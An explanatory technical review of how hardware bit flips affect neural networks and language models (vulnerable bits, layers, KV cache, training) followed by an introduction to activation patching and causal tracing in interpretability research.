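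Engineers knew before large language models existed that the effect of a hardware fault depends on which bit it flips. In experiments published in 2017, Li, Hari and colleagues injected faults into a simulated chip running four image classifiers, with 3,000 injections into each hardware component. Their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, reports that high exponent bits caused most of the wrong classifications, especially when they flipped from 0 to 1, while mantissa and sign bits rarely did. More than 80% of the errors that changed an activation by a large amount also changed the classification. The range of the number format also mattered. In one network, a fault had a 1.62% chance of reaching the output in float32 and a 0.28% chance in float16. Before these experiments, according to the retrospective, many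 people believed that neural networks largely tolerated such errors.

For language models, Huang and colleagues rank the formats from most to least resilient as quantised integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues found the same order among the three floating-point formats in Qwen2.5-7B, and versions of that model with weights quantised to 4 or 8 bits performed nearly as well with faults as without them. Quantised weights are whole numbers that share a scale. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit is worth 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight on that scale, so no flip can produce a value anywhere near 10³⁸. The damage to OPT-125M shows that many simultaneous bit flips can still harm a model with 8-bit weights.

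Float32 tolerates random bit flips better than bfloat16 in these experiments, although both have the same range. This is probably because a random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit in float32, compared with 1 in 16 in bfloat16. But a float32 model also has twice as many bits for particles to hit, which experiments that inject exactly one fault per run don't account for. If each bit is equally likely to flip, dangerous flips of the top exponent bit are equally frequent in both models, and the advantage of float32 disappears.

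### Which blocks are most vulnerable

To compare blocks, Huang and colleagues injected activation faults while the model computed its first output token, keeping the layer type and bit position the same. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored 85.20% without faults. Faults in any of the first 29 blocks reduced this to between 81.26% and 82.21%, and faults in any of the last three reduced it to between 80.16% and 80.39%. The score therefore fell by at least about three points whichever block had the fault, and the block's position made a difference of only one or two points.

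Huang and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough check is possible. Their fault-free scores fit a test of 1,162 questions, which at ten injections per question would be 11,620 runs per block. If those runs were independent, chance alone would produce differences of up to about one point between two blocks:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.81 × 0.19 / 11,620) ≈ 0.01

The runs are not independent, because they share questions. Repeating each question ten times adds less information than asking new ones, which widens the true margin of error, but using the same questions for every block narrows it. A ranking within the first 29 blocks would mean little, since their scores differ by less than a point. The drop at the end is more convincing because the last three blocks all score below the other 29. If every block were equally vulnerable, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,960. Huang and colleagues chose the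 dividing line after seeing the data, which weakens the argument somewhat, but they report a similar drop in the last three or four blocks of their other models.

They explain this by self-correction, in which later blocks repair errors from earlier ones, but too few blocks follow the last ones to repair theirs. Some active response does seem necessary, because an error that simply stayed in the residual stream would reach the end at the same size whether it had entered at block 3 or block 30. However, the typical size of the activations may differ between blocks, in which case the same flip would cause a larger error in some blocks than in others.

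Other studies do not support a general rule that late blocks are the weak ones:

- Xie and colleagues found earlier layers slightly more vulnerable in their two models.
- In Chai and colleagues' tests, the first block was by far the weakest in Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with an error rate close to 0.3. The weak spots of GPT2-large lay at blocks 0 to 2, 13, 21, 23 and 27.
- Li and colleagues saw vulnerability rise towards the output in two image classifiers that used normalisation, but not in one without it.
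- *GoldenTransformer* (2025) reports flips of mantissa bits in the first ten layers of GPT-2, of which only those in layer 7 significantly worsened its predictions. With ten separate tests at the 5% level, at least one false alarm would occur about 40% of the time.
- When the researchers behind *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* deleted or swapped whole layers, changes at both ends of the model did the most damage.

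The two studies might disagree partly because they looked at different stages of the computation. Huang and colleagues injected faults while the model processed a single token, so an early error could not spread to other tokens. Xie and colleagues studied the model as it read the prompt, when an early error can spread to later tokens through attention in the many blocks that follow. Neither study tested this explanation.

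### Which components are most vulnerable

Within the last block, the differences are much larger. Faults in the output of the down-projection, the matrix that narrows the perceptron's result back to the width of the residual stream, reduced accuracy on BoolQ as follows:

| Model | Without faults | With faults in the down-projection | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 76.78% | 7.22 |
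| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 72.13% | 10.00 |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 74.58% | 10.43 |

These losses are much larger than the noise estimated for ARC. The matrix that widens the vector at the start of the perceptron was the most resilient part, and normalisation and the matrix that produces queries, keys and values fell in between. Xie and colleagues also found the down-projection sensitive, along with attention's output projection, which writes attention's result into the residual stream.

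How vulnerable the components outside the blocks appear depends on how researchers measure it. Chai and colleagues found that the layer that produces the logits was the most vulnerable component. *ALBERTA* (2023) reports the same for the final layer of two transformers that classify images, and attributes it to the layer's closeness to the output. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a different order of vulnerability when they flipped weight bits in three models that were solving competition maths problems. With errors in attention or the perceptron, the models went from faulty reasoning to meaningless tokens at error rates between one bit in ten billion and one in a hundred million. Errors in the logit layer degraded the output more gradually, and the embeddings, the table that converts each input token into its first vector, tolerated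 the highest error rates.

The two measures differ because Chai and colleagues counted only faults that had already changed a component's result, whereas Wen and colleagues flipped a given share of each component's bits, so larger components received more flips. The perceptrons contain over 60% of the weights in these models. The embeddings are probably less vulnerable because the model reads only the rows for tokens that occur in the text, so many flips there have no effect.

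### Does narrowing a vector amplify errors?

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the down-projection to its shape. In Phi, the first matrix of the perceptron expands 3,072 numbers to 16,384, and the down-projection compresses the vector again. They think the expansion spreads an error out and dilutes it, while the compression concentrates it. They based this explanation on a comparison of each component's resilience with its dimensions, and did not test the effect of changing the width alone.

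Widening alone does not reduce an error's relative size. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, so an error of 1 in its first number gives an R of 0.2. Copying each number gives (3, 3, 4, 4), with a length of 5√2, and an error of (1, 1, 0, 0), with a length of √2, so R is still 0.2. Multiplying by a wide matrix of random weights also leaves R about the same on average. Trained weights may suppress or amplify particular errors, depending on the values learned in training as well as the matrix's width.

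The injection point is a bigger problem for the explanation. LLMFI flips a bit after a component has computed its result, so an error in the output of the widening matrix enters after the widening. The next matrix it passes through is the down-projection, which narrows. If narrowing amplified errors, these faults should do great damage, yet they did the least. Faults in the output of the down-projection did the most, even though they enter after that narrowing step.

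One wrong number is a smaller part of a wider output. For numbers of similar size, widening the output from 3,072 to 16,384 numbers reduces R by a factor of about 2.3. That could matter for moderate errors, but not much for a flip that multiplies a number by 65,536.

The width explanation also does not easily account for the sensitivity of attention's output projection in Xie and colleagues' tests, since that projection does not narrow the vector. They attribute the sensitivity to the normalisation that follows both sensitive components, and they showed directly that a large error distorts its statistics. Yang proposes a rule of thumb that a layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function follows it. The two sensitive components also write straight into the residual stream, whereas errors in queries, keys or the widening matrix first pass through softmax or the rest of the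 perceptron.

In a standard transformer, the down-projection has all of these properties, so comparing components cannot separate their effects. The experiments give good evidence that the down-projection is fragile, but they show only a correlation between this fragility and narrowing. The direct path into the residual stream fits the results better.

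## How an error persists through later tokens, cached memory and training

An error can outlast the pass in which it arose in three ways:

- Through the text, when the model reads a wrong token back in, like the "7" in the payment order.
- Through the KV cache, where a wrong key or value can affect later tokens even if the error has not changed any token so far.
- Through the weights. Reloading the model repairs a weight that went wrong in memory, but not one that went wrong during training, because the saved copy is wrong too.

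### How much answers suffer

Sun and colleagues injected 13 million faults of three types: one flipped bit in an activation, two in an activation, and two in a weight. On average, performance fell by 2.28% of its fault-free level. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with weight faults on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% in the same test. Model size made no clear difference among five versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

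Faults lowered performance by 1.65% on average in multiple-choice tests and by 3.2% in generative tasks such as maths, translation and summarising. In the multiple-choice tests, the models scored each option without generating text, and the highest-scoring option counted as the answer, so an error mattered only if it changed which option scored highest. In a generative task, a wrong token can cause more errors in the rest of the answer. In one example, a fault changed a plus to a minus in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong result.

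Weight faults appear to cause most of the average loss, even though that example highlights wrong tokens. GSM8K scores fell by 3.85% on average. If this is a plain average over two models and three types of fault, the six losses total 23.1 percentage points, and the two weight-fault results account for 22.45 of those points. The four activation-fault results then average less than 0.2 points. An error in a single pass rarely changed the final answer to a maths problem, but a weight that stayed wrong often did.

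A test of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning before a model's answer, fits this reading. Activation faults during the reasoning left accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged. Weight faults reduced it to about 90% of the fault-free level, and the loss was larger when the prompt told the models to give only the final number. Sun and colleagues think that a model can recover from a wrong token in its reasoning but not once it is writing the answer. For activation faults, however, the design favoured reasoning. The researchers injected those faults only while the model was reasoning, and a random fault among many reasoning tokens is less likely to hit a decisive one than a fault in an answer of a few tokens.

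The way the program picks tokens can also limit the effect of a fault. Greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring token at each step. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, six in this test, and finally chooses the most probable one, so it can drop a text that contains an unlikely wrong token. With two-bit activation faults, beam search made a fine-tuned translation model and a fine-tuned summarising model more reliable. The gains for other models were not statistically significant. Two candidates worked about as well as six and took less time.

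### Faults during the prompt, the first token and the rest

Huang and colleagues injected faults separately into prefill, the first output token and the decode loop. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for their three models, in percentage points, calculated from their reported accuracies. It leaves out two multilingual tests on which the models did poorly even without faults.

| Stage of the fault | Multiple choice, activation fault | Multiple choice, weight fault | Maths and code, activation fault | Maths and code, weight fault |
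|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| First token | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Decode loop | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the multiple-choice tests, the first token is the answer, so later faults have almost no effect. An activation fault in the pass that produces this token does more damage than any other fault in these tests, while a weight fault in the same pass does little. Huang and colleagues suggest that weight faults take time to show their effects. A weight error probably also does less damage because it reaches the result only after being multiplied by an activation, which is often small.

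The figures for the decode loop are low partly because of the experiment's design. On HumanEval, a programming test, the models could write up to 512 tokens and the tool injected each fault at a random step, so some faults came after a short answer was already complete. In a separate test on Phi, the researchers injected faults at fixed steps from the 2nd to the 64th token. Early faults did more lasting damage than late ones, perhaps because the first tokens determine the approach a solution takes.

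Huang and colleagues also took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and 64th tokens. At most steps, the model still answered correctly nearly every time, but at two steps its accuracy fell by up to 10%. They think the sensitive tokens are probably numbers used in the calculation rather than words such as "the". They saw the same pattern in other problems, and they leave the difficult question of how to predict these steps to later work.

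On all four maths and programming tests, weight faults at the first token caused a slightly larger average loss than faults during prefill. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that a weight fault disturbs the model throughout the rest of the answer. If it does, a fault that starts during prefill should do at least as much damage, because it also damages the stored context. The differences, of 0.3 to 0.8 points, may be due to chance. Alternatively, the tool may have corrupted the weight only during the chosen stage, in which case these experiments understate the harm from a weight that stays wrong.

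### Errors in the KV cache

In the experiments above, errors entered the cache only indirectly, when the model computed keys and values from faulty numbers. Huang and colleagues also flipped bits directly in the cache and measured accuracy on ARC, the school science test. Accuracy fell by amounts ranging from 0.23 points for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Phi. Weight faults during prefill lowered accuracy more, by 1.29 points for DeepSeek and 1.38 for Phi. A cached number belongs to one token in one layer, whereas the model applies a weight to every token. Keys and values were about equally sensitive.

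The loss of accuracy differs greatly between layers. In Phi, faults in the cache of layer 8 reduced accuracy from 85.20% to 82.50%, while faults in layer 9 reduced it to 73.33%. If the faults were otherwise the same as in the main cache test, layer 9 would account for almost half of Phi's average loss, although it is one of 32 layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers do more than others to gather context, but they did not test this, and the sensitive layers vary with the task and model.

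### Why the two studies disagree

Sun and colleagues report that memory faults do more damage than computation faults. Huang and colleagues report the same for maths and programming, but in their multiple-choice tests, computation faults at the first token did the most damage.

Most of this disagreement comes from the timing of the faults. In Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model processed the whole text at once and the fault hit a random activation, usually at a token somewhere in the middle. The closest match in Huang and colleagues' study is a fault during prefill, where weight faults also did more damage than activation faults (1.2 points versus 0.8). Only Huang and colleagues aimed faults at the pass over the last prompt token, from which the model computes its answer.

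The fault model explains some of the difference in the size of the losses. One-bit weight faults during prefill lowered the GSM8K score by an average of 1.93 points, or 3.2% of the fault-free score. Sun and colleagues found losses of 9.36% and 13.09%. They flipped two bits, which roughly doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, and the original version of Qwen2.5-7B uses bfloat16, which is less resilient than float16.

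Losses measured in percentage points can also look misleadingly small. The largest average loss for any task in the LLMFI experiments was 5.0 points, on HumanEval, which looks much smaller than 13.09%. But without faults, the models solved only 42.43% of the problems, so they lost 11.8% of their fault-free score.

The disagreement about mixture-of-experts models is harder to resolve. Such a model has several perceptrons, called experts, in place of one, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues compared an 18.4-billion-parameter model that uses two of eight experts per token with the ordinary ("dense") Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model was slightly less resilient on multiple-choice tests and more resilient on generative ones. Huang and colleagues compared Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE with the smaller dense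 Phi model and found it clearly more resilient to memory faults, on multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Dense Phi, loss from weight faults during prefill | Phi-3.5-MoE, same faults |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1.38 points | 0.66 points |
| BoolQ | 2.33 points | 1.50 points |

Both groups used ARC, so the task cannot explain the difference. The metric cannot explain it either, because dividing by the fault-free scores gives losses of 1.6% and 0.7%, which leaves the order unchanged.

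The two explanations also conflict. Huang and colleagues report that only 20 to 30% of the experts are active on these tests, so a fault in an inactive expert does nothing. Sun and colleagues point out that different tokens use different experts. About a quarter of the tokens in a prompt will pass through the faulty expert, and the error spreads to other tokens and changes which experts the router selects later. If the router distributed tokens evenly, the chance that 20 tokens would all miss a given expert would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. So inactive experts should offer little protection while a model processes a long prompt, unless the router selects a few of them much more often than the rest. They offer more protection when the model generates one token at a time, which fits the better results on generative tasks.

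The remaining possible reasons for the disagreement are the fault model and the choice of models. Each study compared one mixture-of-experts model with one dense model. One used Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft trained, and the other used an unofficial model published by a Hugging Face user, so the two routers may behave quite differently. Two pairs are too few to show whether mixture-of-experts models are generally more or less resilient than dense ones.

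Both groups agree that the router is sensitive. Sun and colleagues injected weight faults only into routers while the model was translating. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those (about 37% of all runs) at least one output token also changed. Translation quality fell by about 2%. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, so a random fault would rarely hit it.

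### Changed answers and wrong answers

An error in the cache can affect more than one conversation. Many products put the same instructions, called the system prompt, before every user's message. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, computes the keys and values for this shared text once and reuses that copy for every request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) measures how often an error in that copy makes answers wrong and how often it changes them without making them wrong.

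They flipped one bit in a cached value of Qwen3-8B, at 30 random positions in a system prompt of 96 tokens. They flipped either the top mantissa bit, which changes a number by between a quarter and a half of its size, or the sign bit. Applying each flip to many questions gave 188,340 combinations of flip and question. In all of them, the model's answer was correct without the flip. The results for the mantissa bit were:

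| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The sign bit gave nearly the same figures. A program can change in many ways and still pass its tests, while a trivia answer has only a few words, so a change is much more likely to make it wrong. But the flips changed trivia answers so rarely that about 0.3% of correct answers became wrong in each task, so the 59% does not mean that the flips were more dangerous for trivia than for programming.

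The 2.3% for programming is based on only 20 harmful results, all on the same four problems, and its 95% interval is 0 to 6.2%. The interval for trivia is 40 to 76%. The automatic scoring was also sometimes too strict, marking "Tamar River" wrong because the expected answer was "Tamar". The researchers judged from their own reading that 47% of the changes to trivia answers did harm.

Even without a fault, answers can change between runs because a server processes several requests together, and a different mix of requests slightly changes the rounding. This changed 11% of the MBPP+ answers, almost as many as a bit flip did, but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip. An experiment that counts every changed output as corruption could therefore record nearly as much damage from normal operation as from a hardware fault.

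Almost all harmful results occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each question 16 times with random sampling and no fault, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, 11% of the questions were fragile, and all 204 harmful results occurred on them. On MMLU-Pro, half were fragile, and they accounted for 627 of 659 harmful results. Changes in general, harmful or not, tended instead to occur where the two most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

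The evidence for this pattern is fairly strong. The researchers first saw it in a smaller experiment, then wrote down their prediction before testing it on MMLU-Pro and new trivia questions. The results may understate the pattern, because 16 samples miss some fragile questions. A question that the model gets wrong one time in 20 has a 44% chance of being answered correctly in all 16 samples. A flip seems to push the model onto another path that it might have taken by chance, which matters only if some of those paths lead to a wrong answer. The harm from a flip in a real product therefore depends on how many fragile questions its users ask.

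The study also included a refusal task, in which the system prompt described a support assistant for a small software company and told it to decline requests for medical advice. The researchers wrote 100 borderline medical requests and used 89 that the model declined with this instruction and answered without it. At the mantissa bit, 11 of the 30 flips caused at least one failure. There were 12 failures in the 2,670 combinations of flip and request (0.45%), and they occurred on two of the 89 requests. In both cases the model began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim. It linked a stiff neck to the pillow or sleeping position, and said that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment.

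The flips changed 17% of the replies in this task, so about 2.6% of the changed replies were failures, close to the share for programming. The two requests were among those on which the model sometimes failed even without a fault. The refusals came from an instruction in the prompt, and neither medical claim was especially dangerous. The result shows that a small cache error can break a refusal after it has begun, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when a model has learned in training to refuse dangerous requests.

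The total harm grows with the number of requests that read the faulty copy:

expected wrong answers = harm rate × number of requests

At the error rate for trivia, 10,000 requests would produce about 31 wrong answers. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), found no sign that the effect faded over 100 requests. It also tested all 16 bit positions in 2,400 trials. Flips in 13 of the positions changed the output but left it coherent, while most of the nonsensical outputs came from flips in the upper exponent bits. Most cached blocks soon fall out of use, but Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from one large provider that include system prompts that stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

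The error also spreads into other parts of the cache. When a new conversation starts, the model computes the keys and values of the user's message from the faulty cached system prompt, so they become slightly wrong too. If the server cached the message before the flip, those keys and values stay correct. On TriviaQA, harm was about twice as frequent for new messages (0.31%) as for messages cached before the flip (0.16%), while MMLU-Pro showed no clear difference. All of these harm rates come from one model and one system prompt, and the flips affected cached values but not keys.

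### Errors that enter the weights during training

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software calculates gradients, which indicate how the loss would change with each weight. The optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. An error in any step can end up in the weights, which all later training builds on.

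*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* paired each of 15 faulty machines with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. The software made healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference came from the hardware. To measure errors in single components, the researchers replaced the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after each component, which stopped errors from accumulating. The share of wrong values in attention's forward results ranged from zero on some machines to 2.9% on the worst, and errors often came in bursts. When the researchers instead reset the faulty machine's weights to match the healthy machine's after every training step, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradients' norm.

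The researchers then let the errors accumulate while training an 8-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps. The loss stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The drift rate was similar on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that the errors only trigger the drift, and that training itself amplifies small differences.

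Hardware errors can change a model's weights without making the model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks, and its accuracy on most of the faulty machines was close to that on the healthy machine. For comparison, they shuffled the training data differently on a healthy machine, which changed 6.7% of the model's answers on the reading test CosmosQA. Hardware errors changed at most 6.2% of the answers on that test, except on one machine that failed completely. On ScienceQA, however, reshuffling changed 14.6% of the answers and the errors on one machine changed 21.5%, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the errors never changed more answers than reshuffling did.

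The machine that failed, Node 6, produced models with zero accuracy on CosmosQA and RACE, another reading test. On CosmosQA, the loss jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. On two other machines, a similar jump came earlier, and the models recovered as training continued. A machine's error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the model. In the component tests, Node 6 got only about two in a billion attention values wrong. The machine with the highest error rate, 2.9%, produced a model that scored 90.61% on CosmosQA, almost the same as the 90.79% from a healthy machine.

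Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults, which let them vary the location and frequency. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters while simulating a defect that comes and goes. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did much more damage than those in the forward pass, because they directly corrupt the gradients used to update the weights.

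Training software usually limits this damage by gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradients if their combined length exceeds a threshold:

new gradients = gradients × threshold / length

If a fault makes the length infinite, this formula multiplies every gradient by zero. The model then learns nothing from that step's data, and the optimizer keeps moving the weights in their previous direction. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, but they point out that one faulty GPU in a large training run could waste a whole step for thousands of others.

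The effect depended strongly on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.30 without faults. Faults in one calculation of the backward pass changed it as follows:

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, a fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted for one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Models trained without faults had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues describe these rates as a stress test, since faults are much rarer in real data centres. When their software detected suspicious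 steps and repeated them, the final loss returned to normal.

A fault can cause a large jump in the training loss without doing lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into each component of two small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in one component's output, flipping four bits in each. They recorded the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Faults in the attention values and the perceptron caused large jumps that mostly faded. Faults in the attention queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest change at the end.

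They explain that the softmax bounds the resulting numbers, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens, and the optimizer adjusts the weights accordingly. Altenbernd and colleagues had found the forward pass fairly robust, but their measurements were less sensitive because the final loss of their healthy models varied by about 0.006 depending on the random starting weights. Repeated healthy runs in the other study differed by less than 0.0005, and that study also corrupted far more numbers at a time.

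Xia and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights, injecting errors 813 times in 814 steps. With 100,000 wrong numbers per injection, training broke down completely. With ten, the final weights differed from the healthy ones by 0.69%, and perplexity rose by 4.04 for Llama and 5.43 for Qwen. These increases were only about 2%, because perplexity was still high so early in training. The faulty and healthy models still ranked the same next token first about 94% of the time.

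None of the three training studies measured safety behaviour, such as whether the models refused dangerous requests or followed instructions about what not to do. They report only loss, perplexity, changes in the weights and accuracy on ordinary questions. An unchanged loss is weak evidence that safety behaviour is intact, since models with nearly the same loss had different weights and, after fine-tuning, gave different answers to some questions. Developers often teach refusals through fine-tuning, so a late jump in the loss like the one on Node 6 could damage them as well. A model that had lost only some of its refusals might still pass every test in these studies.

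## Activation patching and what it says about causes

Fault injection can show that errors in one layer do more damage than errors in another, but it cannot show what the model used the damaged values for. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, use activation patching to find that out. They copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes.

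### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting from two similar prompts that differ in one key fact. For example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then makes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the experimenter saves its activations.
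2. In the changed run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the saved one. The model computes everything that depends on it from the copied value.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every activation of interest. A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the changed run and 2 after patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale such results so that the changed run counts as 0 and the clean run as 1:

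restored share = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

In this invented example, one activation brings back three quarters of the model's preference for Paris.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum run locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that represent the language. Copying an activation that is the same for both prompts has no effect, even if the answer depends on it. So a component that only represents that a place name should come next would not show up in the Louvre example, although a bit flip there could still ruin the answer.

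### Restoring a value and corrupting one

The example restores a clean value in a changed run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Experimenters can also copy in the other direction, putting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether the model stops answering "Paris". This tests whether the original value was necessary. Fault injection resembles this second test, since it puts a wrong value into a healthy run.

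The two tests can give different answers about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | Breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of A and B | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still right |

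If C needs only one of A and B, the two are redundant. An experimenter who only corrupts values would conclude that neither matters, just as an engineer would count an error in either as masked.

A component can also be "sufficient" in a patching experiment without producing the answer on its own. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, even though the head is necessary, because that value already includes the effect of the head's output.

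In larger models, restoring one activation often recovers only part of the behaviour. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, in which researchers corrupted the tokens of the model's answer, which disturbed the confidence it then stated. Restoring the activation at one token position brought back part of the original confidence, and restoring it at another brought back nearly all of it. Restoring the activation at the token right after the first of these positions had almost no effect. The researchers had expected partial recovery because the corruption kept spreading through all the other positions and layers.

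### Other replacement values and narrower patches

The replacement does not have to come from a matching prompt:

- Zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning to the model and may be a value that the component never produces.
- A mean. The average over many inputs removes what is specific to this input and keeps what the inputs have in common.
- Noise. Experimenters usually add random numbers to the vectors of some input tokens to create the changed run, and then restore clean values one at a time.
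- A value from another input. This can come from a matched prompt, as with the Colosseum, or from unrelated text.

A copied value normally affects every later component that takes it as input. In path patching, the experimenter lets the copied value reach only one later component. This can show whether one component influences the output directly or only through another, which ordinary patching cannot distinguish.

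Exact patching needs a separate run for each activation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still often use, has 144 attention heads, so testing each head at each token of a ten-token prompt takes 1,440 runs. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper approximation called attribution patching, which uses the gradient:

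estimated effect ≈ (clean activation − changed activation) × gradient of the logit difference

For vectors, the multiplication is a dot product. One backward pass through the changed run gives the gradients for all activations at once, and researchers then check the most promising candidates with exact patching. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. This assumption can be roughly right for the difference between two similar prompts. The estimate would be useless for a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768, because the slope at 0.5 is almost no help in predicting the model's output at 32,768.

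### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, an early and influential use of patching on language models, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) 1,000 factual statements to complete. For the changed run, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

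The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring only the perceptron outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoration also had a strong effect in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model produces its answer there.

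Meng and colleagues concluded that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. They supported this by editing the weights of one such perceptron to change the model's answer. However, finding where a model recalls a fact does not show where best to change it.

### How the choice of method changes the location

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise (for example, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum), the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high.

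Another part of the peak came from restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done for perceptrons. Restoring a single layer produced only a weak peak. When noise was the corruption and probability was the measure, restoring three, five or ten layers at once had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring layers one at a time. Layers may work together, so the larger figure isn't necessarily wrong, but it describes the group of layers, not any one of them.

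The measure of the output also changed which tokens seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last token of the subject and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Changed run | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In three of the four combinations, more of the effect is at the last token, where Meng and colleagues found it. In the fourth, which uses noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens matter more.

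Probability and logit difference give different results because probability depends on the logits exponentially. In the Paris example, if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 95% in the clean run, 27% in the changed run and 88% after patching. The restored share would then be 0.90 by probability, compared with 0.75 by logit difference. By accuracy it would be 1, since the patched model answers "Paris".

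Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this in a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed a menu to". The right answer is "Mary", and two attention heads consistently lower its score. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the average probability of the original answer fell to 3%. Restoring a harmful head could then lower it by at most three more points. The logit difference revealed both heads, but probability revealed only one.

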